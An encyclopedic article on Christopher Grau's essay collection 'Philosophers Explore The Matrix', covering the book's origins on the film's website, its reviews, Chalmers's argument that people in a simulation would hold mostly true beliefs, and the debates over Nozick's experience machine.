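# Christopher Grau's "Philosophers Explore The Matrix" (2005)

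## What is the book, how did it come about, and how was it received?

Christopher Grau's *Philosophers Explore The Matrix* (2005) is a collection of fourteen essays about the science-fiction film *The Matrix* (1999) and its sequels. Grau, then an assistant professor of philosophy at Florida International University, edited it for Oxford University Press. Most of the sixteen contributors are academic philosophers, including David Chalmers, Hubert Dreyfus, Colin McGinn and Andy Clark. Two are scholars of religion, and one, Kevin Warwick, is a robotics researcher. Most of the essays had already appeared on the film's official website, where Grau ran a philosophy section. The contributors use the film to examine whether people in a simulated world would be deceived about it, what would be bad about living there, and whether artificial minds deserve moral consideration.

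The film's hero, Neo, is a computer hacker who believes he is living in 1999. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Matrix, The*, the actual date is about two centuries later. Neo has spent his whole life in a pod, wired to a tower alongside countless other people, while the intelligent machines that have taken over the Earth use human bodies as batteries. To keep their captives docile, the machines feed them a shared simulation, the Matrix, which nobody inside can tell from reality. A rebel leader, Morpheus, wakes Neo, who goes back into the Matrix to fight its Agents, programs in human form led by Agent Smith. Another rebel, Cypher, is tired of the grim world outside and betrays his friends to the machines. In return he wants a pleasant life in the Matrix and no memory of the deal.

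### From website to book

The philosophy section opened on 20 November 2002, according to Warner Bros.'s *Philosophy and The Matrix* (2002), the introduction and news page that Grau signed as editor. He started with three short pieces of his own and essays by McGinn, Hubert Dreyfus and his son Stephen, Richard Hanley, Iakovos Vasiliou, Warwick, Frances Flannery-Dailey and Rachel Wagner. On 20 March 2003, less than two months before the first sequel reached cinemas, he added essays by James Pryor, Chalmers, Julia Driver, Michael McKenna and John Partridge.

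Neither announcement mentions two of the book's essays, one by Tim Mawson and one by Clark. On 30 April, a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, scarabic's *Philosophy and The Matrix* (2003), still gave 20 March as the latest update, so the two essays probably went up after that, if they went up at all. Clark's very likely did, since the University of Edinburgh's archive record for Clark's *The Twisted Matrix* (2004) gives the website's address as well as the book's details. It is unclear when Mawson's followed.

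Clark's record also lists the book under another title, "Philosophical Essays on the Matrix", and dates it 2004. The Library of Congress number of Grau's volume begins with 2004 too, which suggests that Oxford had expected to publish it about a year earlier than it did. The paperback came out on 24 November 2005 and the hardback a month later. The only explanation for the delay is a rumour. The philosopher Allan Hazlett, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, had heard that "some legal mess or other" was to blame, but he does not say who told him (Hazlett, 2006).

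Oxford's description of Grau's book calls the essays "new", which is an overstatement, but the book does more than reprint the site. Several titles changed, and Wagner and Flannery-Dailey's essay, first written before the sequels, covers them in the book. Grau also added a general introduction and an appendix of older texts that his contributors often return to, with extracts from Plato's *Republic*, Descartes's *Meditations*, Berkeley's *Principles of Human Knowledge*, Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* and Putnam's *Reason, Truth, and History*.

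Grau told readers at the outset that the essays, though published on the studio's own website, did not give an authorised meaning of the film. Lana and Lilly Wachowski, who wrote and directed *The Matrix*, had kept fairly quiet about its philosophy and religious symbols, and each essay gave only its author's opinion. Some essays teach readers about problems that philosophers have worked on for centuries, others use the film to introduce their authors' own views, and a few do both. Chalmers (2003), for example, wrote most of *The Matrix as Metaphysics* for people with no background in philosophy, but he also meant it as a serious contribution and put the technical connections in notes at the end.

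In his own pieces, Grau asked whether all our experience might be illusory and, if it were, whether that would matter. He thought these were the two questions the film raised most prominently.

### Dreams, demons and vats

The book's opening chapter, "Bad Dreams, Evil Demons, and the Experience Machine", covers the same topics as Grau's three website pieces. The Warner Bros. version begins with an argument from Descartes's *Meditations* (1641). People who are dreaming usually take the dream for reality. Descartes's narrator recalls being convinced that he was sitting by the fire in his dressing gown when he was undressed in bed, and he can find no sure sign that distinguishes dreaming from being awake. Pinching himself wouldn't help, because he might dream the pinch. So he seems to have no justification for believing that he is awake now, and therefore none for believing that the world he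 experiences is real.

Descartes meant this argument to have a limit. The narrator reasons that dreams must draw on something that existed before them, just as a painter can invent a scene but not the pigments. Two and three make five whether the narrator is awake or asleep. Descartes was a mathematician and no skeptic, and at this stage he wanted to show that truths of reason are more certain than anything we learn through the senses.

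Descartes then removes the limit by supposing that a demon "of the utmost power and cunning" devotes all its energies to deceiving him. The sky, the earth, colours and sounds could all be delusions, and the demon could also make him go wrong every time he adds two and three. Any proof he offered against the demon might be another of its deceptions.

Philosophers now tend to replace the demon with a computer that feeds experiences to a brain kept alive in a vat of liquid. Grau takes his statement of the argument from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. If you were such a brain, your experience would be exactly what it is now. Since your experience is all you have to go on, nothing can reveal which situation you are in. Grau points out that the film is closer to this story than to the dream argument, because Neo's false world is the work of other minds, not his own.

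Descartes thought he could escape radical doubt. He argued that he could not doubt his own existence, because doubting requires a doubter. He also argued that his idea of a perfect God could only have come from such a God, who would not permit deception on this scale. Philosophers still debate the first argument, and few have accepted the second. Grau tells his readers that no other solution is generally accepted either.

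Grau gives the most room to a reply from Hilary Putnam, who in 1981 questioned whether the story is coherent. Putnam imagined that all sentient beings are brains in vats, tended by automatic machinery that gives them one collective hallucination. He argued that those beings could not say or think that they were brains in vats. Grau's reconstruction starts from the point that words have no magical connection to things. A dog that happens to scratch "Ed" in the sand with a stick has not referred to anybody called Ed, nor has someone who has never heard of the film referred to Neo by making a noise like "Neo" while sneezing. To refer to a thing, a speaker needs the right kind of causal connection with it, although Grau admits that it is notoriously hard to specify what makes a connection the right kind.

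A woman who has lived in the Matrix since birth has never had any contact with a chicken. When she uses the word "chicken", she refers at best to computer representations. The same holds for her words "body" and "pod". She might say that she is just a body stuck in a pod, with a computer supplying her sensations. If she is not in the Matrix, she is plainly wrong. If she is in the Matrix, her words cannot refer to the real bodies and pods outside it, and Grau concludes that her statement is false in that case too.

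The last step depends on what her words do refer to. If they refer to simulated bodies and simulated pods, her statement is false, because her simulated body is sitting in a simulated office and not in a simulated pod. If they refer to nothing, her statement seems empty rather than false. Either way, she has not said truly that she is in the Matrix, which is all Putnam needs. But the argument is less comforting than it may sound. Grau describes such a person as doubly trapped, unable to know her situation or to express it. The argument also applies only to lifelong captives. If the machines had put a woman into a pod last week, her word "chicken" would still refer to real chickens. Chalmers, in the chapter that has drawn the most attention, goes further and argues that most of what lifelong inhabitants believe would be true.

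Grau's second question is whether illusion would matter. He considers it by discussing Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that supplies any experience its user wants, and the case that can be made for Cypher.

### What kind of illusion is the Matrix?

Mawson's chapter sets out George Berkeley's argument for idealism, the view that physical things exist only as ideas in minds, and gives a sympathetic account of Descartes's doubts. Hazlett counts Mawson among several contributors who agree with Chalmers that most beliefs of people in the Matrix would be true. An idealist can easily reach that conclusion, because if a chair is only a set of ideas, it can exist without a material chair behind them.

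McGinn is more interested in the psychology of the captives. His essay, also published in the journal *Think* (McGinn 2003), opposes the usual assumption that the machines produce hallucinations. He argues that a hallucination is made of percepts, the same kind of state as seeing something, whereas a dream is made of mental images, like the one you form when you picture your mother's face. You can form an image at will, for example by deciding to picture the Eiffel Tower, but you cannot see the tower simply by deciding to. Neo gradually learns to control the objects around him, including the Agents' bullets. McGinn says this makes sense only if those objects are images, so the story is coherent only if the people in the pods are dreaming. On his reading, Neo is a lucid dreamer, someone who knows that he is dreaming and can control the dream.

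McGinn's argument is neat but too hasty. Ordinary dreamers have no conscious control over their dreams, which McGinn explains by supposing that an unconscious will directs them. Neo's powers also have a more ordinary explanation. If he can alter the program, it will send him different percepts, so he doesn't have to control any percept directly by will. This would also explain why the Agents see the bullets stop, which mental images private to Neo would not.

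Clark's essay gives another reason for doubt. He writes that real dreaming is an altered state, like those some drugs induce, in which the brain shuts out normal sensory input, memory is distorted, reasoning and self-reflection weaken, and emotions intensify. People in the Matrix, by contrast, hold down jobs and follow arguments. Clark considers the film "an exercise in ambivalence" with the dream at its centre, and in his subtitle he asks whether the Matrix is a dream, a simulation or a hybrid.

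Partridge, a specialist in ancient Greek philosophy, compares the film with Plato's cave, whose prisoners have only ever seen shadows on a wall and take them for the real world. Beyond the obvious similarities, Partridge argues that both stories are about self-knowledge. Neo and Plato's freed prisoner both have to make a hard journey from darkness to light, and they learn to care for their souls by examining themselves.

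Wagner and Flannery-Dailey trace the film's borrowings from Buddhism and from Gnosticism, a family of ancient religious movements. Gnostics taught, according to Salon's *The Matrix Way of Knowledge* (2003), that an evil or ignorant maker created the material world and that immortal sparks lie asleep in it. Wagner and Flannery-Dailey acknowledge that the two traditions differ in many ways and that the film borrows freely from both. Both traditions share with the film the idea that ordinary reality is a kind of illusion and that enlightenment means waking up from it.

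This kind of blending bothered at least one early reader. In *the matrix returns*, a message to the nettime mailing list, Tauras (2003) doubted that Socrates, Christ, Descartes and Kant were all teaching the same lesson and complained that real conflicts between traditions were getting lost. By his own account he had barely skimmed the essays, and his complaint fits the film better than it fits Wagner and Flannery-Dailey's essay.

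### Reviews, rivals and classrooms

The website attracted attention before the book was published. In May 2003, Salon considered its "high-quality philosophical essays" a more curious feature of the studio's site than the clips of new animation.

Hazlett's January 2006 review is the most searching assessment of the book. He called it "by far the best" of the volumes on the film's philosophy but thought it had arrived about five years late. He wrote that every undergraduate had seen *The Matrix* in 2000, but that by the time the book came out most had not, two "atrocious" sequels had spoiled the film's reputation, and nobody was asking for a course on it any more. He still recommended the book to fans interested in philosophy and, with some supplements, to teachers of introductory classes.

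Hazlett ranked the chapters by Chalmers and Hanley highest, and he also liked those by Pryor, Vasiliou, Mawson, Driver and McKenna. He would have cut four others. The Dreyfuses tried to get from Homer to the twentieth century in one essay, which left him more confused than stimulated. He thought Clark interpreted the film but offered little philosophy. Warwick looked forward to a future like the Matrix and argued against Nozick from the fact that rats and chimpanzees will keep pressing a button that stimulates the pleasure centres of their brains. Hazlett thought undergraduates need help to avoid this kind of reasoning. He said McGinn merely stated controversial views about dreams and cinema and referred readers to his other books.

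Hazlett was half right about McGinn. On the website, McGinn does leave the full defence of his claim that dreams consist of images to a forthcoming book, *Mindsight*. But Hazlett was wrong to write that the chapter contained no argument, because McGinn reasons from that claim to the conclusion that the captives must be dreaming, whatever the faults of his reasoning.

Hazlett's complaint about the book as a whole is more convincing. Anybody who leaves the cinema wondering "How do I know that I'm not in the Matrix?" will find little help in it. Grau and Mawson explain the skeptical problem and Chalmers discusses it briefly, but no chapter surveys the answers that epistemologists have given. Pryor, one of the contributors, is an epistemologist, but his essay is mainly about what would be bad about life in the Matrix. Hazlett also regretted that no contributor defended the standard view that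 the people in the pods are simply deceived.

Other assessments are less detailed. Kimberly Blessing reviewed the book for *The Journal of Value Inquiry* and called it "a noteworthy and respectable contribution to philosophy", a sentence Oxford has used in its publicity. In a longer extract used in the advertising, she recommends it to students who have already decided to see how far the rabbit hole goes. The advertising also includes endorsements from the philosophers Ned Block and Gideon Rosen. Perhaps more tellingly, Parthemore recommended Grau's book in passing to readers who wanted something more thought-provoking than Matt Lawrence's *Like a Splinter in Your Mind*, which Parthemore found often superficial in a 2006 review of the same name.

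Lawrence's book was one of many competitors. SF Encyclopedia lists fifteen books on the film and its sequels from 2002 to 2006, eleven of them dated before Grau's. It says the philosophical ones tend to suffer from their writers' ignorance of written science fiction, which had treated the same issues with more vigour. The main rival was *The Matrix and Philosophy* (2002), edited by William Irwin, who called the film a Rorschach test in which philosophers of every school see their own ideas. Salon (2002) found "some surprisingly deep thoughts" in the book. Irwin's second collection, in 2005, included an essay by Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher known for his argument that we may be living in a simulation. The essay appeared online as *Why Make a Matrix?* (2005). Cultural theorists also published their own books on the film. Herbrechter's *Theory in the Matrix* (2025), an introduction to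 another volume on the film, names seven main predecessors but does not include Grau's.

Hazlett may have been too pessimistic about teaching. Eng writes that the film "practically teaches itself" from the standpoint of traditional Western philosophy and is useful even in courses that are not about cinema. A database of films for philosophy teachers at the University of Newcastle pairs the film with two readings, Descartes's First Meditation and Grau's opening chapter. Grau reused that chapter's title for an article in *Imagine*, a magazine from Johns Hopkins University's Center for Talented Youth. *Bad Dreams, Evil Demons, and the Experience Machine* (Grau, 2010) again compares Neo's situation with the scenarios of Descartes and later philosophers.

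## Would people who had always lived in a simulation have false beliefs?

In "The Matrix as Metaphysics", Chalmers argues that people who had always lived in a simulation would be right about most things. Viewers of the film naturally conclude that Neo was wrong about nearly everything until Morpheus woke him, and the DVD case called our everyday world "a hoax". Chalmers used to find this view obvious too.

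He uses "matrix", with a small m, more broadly than in the film, to mean any artificially designed computer simulation of a world. People are envatted if their minds get their inputs from a matrix and send their outputs to it. The Matrix Hypothesis is that I am envatted and always have been.

David Chalmers illustrates the argument he opposes with his own belief that he is in Tucson, Arizona. According to the argument, he doesn't know that he isn't in a matrix, and if he is in one, he probably isn't in Tucson. So he doesn't know that he is in Tucson, and the same goes for almost everything else he believes about the world around him. In this argument, the Matrix Hypothesis is a skeptical hypothesis, meaning a possibility he can't rule out that would make most of his beliefs false if it were true.

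Chalmers accepts the first step, partly because of Bostrom's simulation argument. Bostrom reasons that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations like ours die out before they reach technological maturity, almost all mature civilisations have no interest in simulating people like us, or we are almost certainly in a simulation, because simulated people vastly outnumber the rest. In 2005 he thought it reasonable to give the last possibility a probability of about 20 per cent, which is more support than Descartes's demon ever had. Chalmers therefore attacks the second step, arguing that even if he is in a matrix, he is still in Tucson.

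### What the Matrix Hypothesis says about the world

Chalmers builds his case from three hypotheses, none of which he thinks anyone can conclusively rule out. According to the Computational Hypothesis, computation underlies all microphysical processes, much as microphysics underlies chemistry. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin and the physicist Stephen Wolfram have proposed something like it. Chalmers isn't sure whether reality could consist of bare zeros and ones or whether something would have to carry them, as voltages do in an ordinary computer, so he allows for a further level beneath the bits. If the hypothesis is true, electrons still exist, just as molecules exist even though they are made of parts.

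According to the Creation Hypothesis, beings outside physical space and time created them and everything in them. Anyone who believes in a God outside space already accepts a version of this, and believers still think they have hands. According to the Mind-Body Hypothesis, my mind is outside physical space and time, but it receives perceptions from the physical world and acts on it. Descartes held a similar view, and if he was right, his body and his chair were still real.

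The Metaphysical Hypothesis combines all three hypotheses and adds that the creators designed the computation to simulate a world. Chalmers says that the combination leaves most ordinary beliefs true, as each hypothesis does on its own. Hazlett makes the same point with an imagined religious believer who thinks that her mind is separate from the physical world and agrees with the physicists who think that world is computational. She would have no reason to give up most of her everyday beliefs. Claims that leave ordinary beliefs true separately can still make them false together, but it is hard to see how these three could make her wrong that there is a table in front of her.

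Chalmers then argues that whoever accepts the Metaphysical Hypothesis should accept the Matrix Hypothesis, and vice versa. If my mind lies outside physical space and exchanges signals with a computation that somebody designed as a simulation, then I am in a matrix. Conversely, suppose I am in a matrix. Then some realm contains my mind and a computer that simulates physical space and time, and beings in that realm created the simulation. Chalmers says this is exactly what the Metaphysical Hypothesis requires. His diagrams of the two hypotheses are the same at the fundamental level. So if I came to believe that I was in a matrix, I should conclude that tables are made of bits, not that there are no tables.

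This claim is about what to believe if we are in fact in a matrix, not about worlds we merely imagine. Suppose we are not in a matrix, and someone wonders what would have happened if machines had put him in one at birth. Chalmers agrees that he would have had no hands and that atoms would not have been made of bits. He compares this with Putnam's thought experiment about XYZ, a liquid that looks and tastes just like water. If our own rivers turn out to have always contained XYZ, then water is XYZ. But if they contain H2O, as we think, a planet with XYZ in its rivers has no water. In both cases, our words keep the meaning our actual surroundings have given them. One reason Chalmers's conclusion sounds so odd may be that a cinema audience sees Neo from outside the matrix.

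### Simulation and reality

An obvious reply is that a matrix only simulates physical processes and doesn't contain them. Chalmers relies on two principles in response, and doesn't claim that simulations are in general the same as what they simulate.

The first is that any abstract computation that could simulate physical space and time could turn out to underlie real physics. To count as a simulation of the physical world, a computation must have an element for every particle, or for whatever else is fundamental, and each element must change as its counterpart does. The computation then has all the causal structure required for physics.

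The second principle is that it doesn't matter what carries out the computation. If physicists discovered bits beneath the electrons and then asked what lay beneath the bits, no answer would persuade them that electrons didn't exist. So Chalmers argues that it doesn't matter whether somebody made the underlying machinery or meant it as a simulation. His one condition is that the computation must cause our experiences in the right way. A simulation with nobody connected to it doesn't meet that condition, so it is just a simulation.

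### Neo's hair and a casino in Las Vegas

Before he leaves the Matrix, Neo believes that he has hair, although his body in the pod is bald. Chalmers says this belief is true because Neo's word "hair", like the word "chicken" in Grau's example, refers to something in the computer. Chalmers calls it virtual hair, and Neo has it. By the same reasoning, the boy who tells Neo "There is no spoon" is wrong, because there is a virtual spoon. Chalmers accepts that nobody can say exactly which bits make up the spoon, but he replies that nobody can say exactly which part of the quantum wavefunction makes up the University of Arizona either, and the university exists.

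Chalmers thinks that some words, such as "friend" and "action", mean the same inside a matrix as outside, so he has to show that people inside have friends in our sense of the word. This is easy in the film's case, since most of the people Neo meets are other captives with minds of their own.

The result changes if the person entered the simulation recently. Suppose Chalmers entered one yesterday and now seems to be gambling in Las Vegas. His belief that he is in Las Vegas is false, because he learned the name outside the simulation, where it refers to the city in Nevada, and he is actually in a laboratory in Tucson. His older beliefs, such as that he was born in Sydney, are still true. By contrast, someone who came into existence this morning in a new matrix, with false memories, would have true beliefs about the present but false ones about the past. Chalmers suspects that the film's Matrix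 may simulate only recent times, in which case Neo's beliefs about the Roman Empire are false even though his beliefs about his hair are true.

Putnam also suggested, in passing, that a brain in a vat might have true beliefs, but Chalmers thinks Putnam's causal account of reference is too weak to show this. Eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" for a substance they believed burning things give off. Real chemical processes caused them to use the word, yet it referred to nothing, and an envatted person's "tree" might fail to refer in the same way. In *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, Chalmers adds that the meanings of words like "three", "object" and "see" don't seem to depend on the speaker's surroundings, so Putnam's reasoning can't show that an envatted person who says "I can see three objects" is right. Chalmers instead asks first what we should say about electrons and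 tables if we discovered computation beneath them, and then draws his conclusions about words. He also rejects Putnam's claim that an envatted person could not correctly think that she was envatted. Her word "brain" may refer only to simulated brains, but the meaning of "envatted" doesn't depend on her surroundings, so she can use it to state her situation correctly.

### The one hypothesis that would take the world away

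Chalmers treats other skeptical stories in a similar way. In a local matrix, the computer simulates one region and perhaps extends it as the inhabitant travels. The inhabitant is right about the room she is in but wrong about distant places. Chalmers compares her with the hero of *The Truman Show*, who unknowingly lives on a film set, and concludes that Truman is worse off than Neo. Descartes's demon must model at least part of a world in its head to work out which experiences to send, so that part of the world exists.

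The Chaos Hypothesis is the only scenario with no external world. In it, my experiences have no cause and form an orderly pattern by an enormous coincidence. Nothing would then correspond to my idea of a chair, and almost everything I believe about the world would be false. In all the other scenarios, something explains why experience is so regular.

Chalmers's view supports an old reply to skepticism. Many philosophers have argued that we are justified in believing in a physical world because it best explains the regularities in our experience. Skeptics answer that a computer or a God sending us experiences would explain those regularities just as simply. If Chalmers is right, we don't need to choose between these explanations, because hands and chairs exist under all of them. The recent and local matrix hypotheses are less simple, since each needs one mechanism for some of our experience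 and another for the rest. The chaos hypothesis explains nothing, so even a very weak preference for good explanations is enough to dismiss it.

Chalmers does not call this a conclusive refutation. He argues that our beliefs would be true in a matrix, but this does not show that they would be knowledge, although he is inclined to think they would. His conclusion also depends on a modest view of what ordinary beliefs require of the world. He writes that "it is because we demand so little that we know so much", and what we demand, in his view, is suitable minds and the right pattern of causes.

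### Do the machines' intentions matter?

Hazlett attacks the second principle. In Putnam's story, nobody built the vats, and the captives' situation is a strange accident. In the film, machines that know what 1999 was like design experiences to fool people. Hazlett thinks how the experiences originate affects what they represent. Suppose a traveller invents an animal, draws it and claims to have discovered it. The drawing represents an animal, not his wish to deceive, even though that wish caused it, and the person he shows it to is deceived. Hazlett says the same is true if the viewer has spent her whole life shut in a house and knows animals only from the traveller's drawings, or if she is shut in a pod and the traveller stimulates her brain instead.

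Neo's case differs from that of the woman in the house, who believes in an animal somewhere beyond the paper when no such animal exists. His belief about his hair does not concern some further hair that his experience copies. He can cut it, and it will still be short the next day, because the computer keeps track of it. Hazlett's view also has a strange consequence. If deceivers built one computer and a freak accident produced an identical one running the same program, he would have to say that the people connected to the first are wrong about their hair and that those connected to the second may well be right.

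Still, the machines deceive their captives about who controls their lives, and Chalmers allows for this kind of deception. If Hazlett were right about the rest, his objection would apply better to the film than to the simulations that Bostrom gives us reason to take seriously. Bostrom imagines those being built by historians, artists and tour operators, who needn't aim to deceive anyone.

### Germs and distances

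Hubert and Stephen Dreyfus agree with Chalmers that most beliefs in a matrix would be true, but they make an exception for beliefs about causes. They think the inhabitants are wrong to believe that their physical universe has causal powers, and perhaps wrong to believe that germs cause disease. Chalmers replies that a computer can run a program only if its physical states cause one another in the pattern the program specifies, so the state that amounts to a virtual germ really does cause the state that amounts to a virtual disease.

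This works for a simulation that tracks every particle, but less well for one that leaves some of them out. Bostrom considers it infeasible to simulate everything down to the subatomic level and expects the builders to fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looks. Such a program might make a man ill according to a table of probabilities and generate the germs only later, when his doctor uses a microscope, so the germs would not have caused his illness. Chalmers accepts that a simulation without microphysics would make some scientific beliefs false. The Dreyfuses' doubt is therefore reasonable for the simulations that are easiest to build.

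Space raises a harder problem. We believe the table stands between two chairs, but nothing in the computer stands between other things in the relevant way. If we directly grasp what it is for one thing to be between two others, the inhabitants of a matrix are wrong about the layout of their whole world. Chalmers answers that spatial words work like "hair" and pick out whatever produces our spatial experiences. He borrows an example from his student Brad Thompson, who imagined a Doubled Earth where the inhabitants use "one metre" for what we call two metres. Chalmers also points out that some physicists think space emerges from something that isn't spatial. If they proved it, everyone would still think there is some distance between London and Paris.

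Chalmers has defended this account ever since, including against Alyssa Ney and Eric Schwitzgebel in *The Virtual as the Digital* (2020). Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers charge him with inconsistency, which Roelofs discusses in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*. Chalmers argues elsewhere that no truth about consciousness follows from purely structural truths, and he counts truths about space as structural. But if he defines space by the experiences it causes, some structural truths already involve consciousness. Roelofs thinks a small change to the premise solves the problem. Chalmers, in *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, denies that structuralism and dualism, as philosophers usually understand them, conflict.

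Chalmers gives his most persuasive answer on space in a later work, *Précis of Reality+*. He grants that we may start out with a picture of space as a simple quality spread through the world exactly as we experience it. That picture is false in a simulation, but modern science has already shown it to be false, and we still believe that tables exist.

### The missing opposition

Hazlett complained that the book lacked dissent and epistemology, and he listed Mawson, Pryor, the Dreyfuses and Clark as sharing Chalmers's position. The Dreyfuses do share it, with the exception just described, but Pryor's agreement is even less certain.

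In *What's So Bad About Living in the Matrix*, Pryor describes Jeremy, who can never leave the Matrix and believes that he works on the 40th floor and often eats steak. Pryor first explains the standard view, on which these beliefs are false, and argues against verificationism, the view that every fact can be discovered. He then asks what Jeremy means by "eating steak". A boy who grows up mistakenly calling his friend Takeshi "Jiro" ends up meaning Takeshi by that name. Perhaps Jeremy likewise means a certain kind of interaction with the program, which he has had many times. Pryor says that this "may be right" for some of Jeremy's concepts, so Hazlett was about half right to count Pryor as an ally. But Pryor also guesses that physicists in the Matrix have fundamentally false beliefs about the laws of nature, whereas Chalmers would admit only that they are wrong to think their particles are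 fundamental.

Some of what Hazlett missed was already in print in Irwin's rival collection. Erion and Smith (2002), in *In Defense of Truth*, assume that the computers deceive Neo and argue that we can know we are not in his position. They say Descartes demanded certainty, but everyday knowledge needs only ordinary good reasons. They add that the demand for certainty defeats itself, since nobody is certain that knowledge requires it. They also call the skeptic's scenario merely possible and very unlikely. Bostrom's argument challenges the claim that it is very unlikely. If there were a 20 per cent chance that you were in a simulation, and simulated people were wrong about their chairs, it would be odd to insist that you know you are sitting in a chair. Chalmers's answer doesn't depend on the simulation being unlikely.

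### From the Matrix to headsets and angels

Chalmers (2018), in *The Virtual and the Real*, extended his view to ordinary virtual reality, arguing that virtual objects are real digital objects, not fictions. This claim is different from the one about Neo. Somebody who puts on a headset for an hour is like the gambler in Las Vegas, because she learned her words outside, so the virtual hair she sees exists but isn't hair. Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, objects that virtual things always copy their originals selectively. This is a good point about games, but it doesn't affect the original essay, where Chalmers stipulates a simulation that leaves nothing out.

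Chalmers turned the idea into a book, *Reality+* (2022), whose central thesis is that virtual reality is genuine reality. There he argues more tightly about simulations. He reasons that photons are whatever plays the role that physics gives to photons, and that digital entities play that role in a simulation. So if we are in a simulation, photons exist and are digital. His argument relies on the view that physical theories describe only structure, which a faithful simulation shares with the world it copies.

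Champagne (2024) opens a critique with a story about Keanu Reeves, who played Neo, explaining the film to a 15-year-old. The teenager asked, "Who cares if it's real?" Champagne says Chalmers would agree with the teenager. That is unfair, since Chalmers cares whether a simulated world is real and has argued for two decades that it is.

In *Kant Meets Cyberpunk*, Schwitzgebel (2017) uses the essay to make a less comforting argument. He takes up Kant's idea that space belongs to the way things appear to us and that we can't know what things are like in themselves. He argues that Kant might be right if we might be living in a computer, because a computer needn't be in space. He imagines an immaterial soul called Angel, who acts as a Turing machine, a simple device that can in principle carry out any computation. Angel's moods serve as the machine's states and imagined musical notes as its symbols.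 Angel's tape is a memory of which note goes with which whole number, and Angel "moves" along it by adding or subtracting one. Such a being could run our entire world without our ever finding out.

Schwitzgebel has some sympathy with Chalmers's reply to skepticism but considers it too optimistic as a general answer, and he notes that Chalmers himself limits its scope. A simulation might not be large and stable, because its builders might have small budgets and modest purposes, such as answering a research question or impressing a potential mate. Chalmers can reply that a small simulation is a more complicated explanation of our experience. But anyone who takes the Matrix Hypothesis seriously because of Bostrom's argument is already reasoning about what builders would make, and builders care about cost. If ours had simulated only a single room for two hours, your belief that Europe exists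 would be false, even though you would still be right about your chair.

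## What would be bad about living in a simulation?

Even if a simulated world is real, as Chalmers thinks, it might be a bad place to live. Cypher disagrees. After nine years outside the Matrix, he eats a simulated steak, knowing that it doesn't exist, and concludes that "ignorance is bliss". He betrays his friends so that he can go back for good and forget that he ever left. The betrayal is plainly wrong, but Grau asks whether Cypher's wish to return is also unreasonable. It is hard to say what he would lose if life inside felt better and he never learned the truth.

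Nozick introduced the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which Grau's text on the Warner Bros. site misdates to 1971. Someone who plugs in for life floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and believes she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Everyone else can plug in too, so she needn't stay unplugged to look after them. Nozick thought most people would refuse, and inferred that they value something besides experience. They want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person and to have contact with reality for its own sake.

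Grau points out that the Matrix leaves its inhabitants more freedom than Nozick's experience machine does. Nozick's user seems to receive a script passively, whereas people in the Matrix make decisions and their world responds. So some people who refuse the machine may dislike losing their free will more than losing contact with reality. Grau thinks many would object to moving permanently into a virtual world even if they kept their free will.

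Cypher could reply that people value freedom and reality only as means to pleasant experiences and have forgotten this. Grau answers with an example from the philosopher Peter Unger. Many people who buy life insurance don't expect to watch over their families after death. They want their dependants to do well whether or not they experience it themselves, and it would be contrived to say that they all buy it just to make a good impression while alive.

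This doesn't prove that such concerns are rational, since, as Grau admits, values can fit together perfectly and still be irrational. But he thinks justification has to stop somewhere. If Cypher asks what justifies wanting to live in the real world, we can ask him what justifies caring only about pleasant experience. If his concern needs no further support, perhaps ours doesn't either. This argument favors neither side, so it gives Cypher no reason to change his mind.

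### Would people refuse the machine?

Nozick's inference starts from a prediction about what people would choose, and philosophers have since tested that prediction. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked students, 24 for each version of the story, to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. Among those told nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent wanted to leave, as The Chronicle of Higher Education reported. That fell to 13 per cent among those told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and was 50 per cent among those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard attributes the results to status quo bias, meaning that people prefer the life they already have, even if it is virtual.

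His version has the opposite fault, because the machine is now the familiar option. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers reviews his own earlier attempt to avoid this problem. He described a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. Of 82 people, 54.5 per cent said the machine would be best for Boris, whereas only 16 per cent of the 79 people who considered Nozick's original story would plug in.

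But Boris would also have far more fun in the machine, and someone who values reality can still think that enough pleasure outweighs it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally long and equally happy. He put it to 81 people online, and 73 chose real life for Boris. Of the other eight, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Hedonists, who believe that only pleasure makes a life better in itself, should have considered the two lives equally good, but only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference.

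These results weaken Nozick's premise more than his conclusion. Whether people would plug in depends heavily on how the question describes the choice, but almost everyone in Rowland's survey valued something besides pleasure. The survey doesn't show how much they valued it, since even a slight preference for reality would decide the choice between equally happy lives.

It also doesn't show that they value reality as such. In 2018 Weijers asked 140 people in the United States to consider a machine for one person that offered a more enjoyable life and no illness, and 42 per cent thought they should accept. In the version he gave another 101 people, all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and could not be reached. This time 68 per cent thought they should accept, although they would meet only enhanced copies of their families inside. Much of reality's appeal seems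 to come from the particular people in it.

In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard adds the example of virtual environments such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. But these users interact with other real people, so the example is better evidence that simulated surroundings don't matter than that simulated companions would be enough.

### Can it matter if you never find out?

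Cypher assumes that what he doesn't know can't hurt him. Some of Pryor's students go further and say that if everything seems to Jeremy as though he works on the 40th floor, then it is "true for him" that he does. This is harmless if it means only that Jeremy believes it. Taken more strongly, it is verificationism, the view that there are no undiscoverable facts. Jeremy would go insane and die if Morpheus tried to show him the truth, so a verificationist has to say that there is no hidden truth about Jeremy's life, or at least none for Jeremy.

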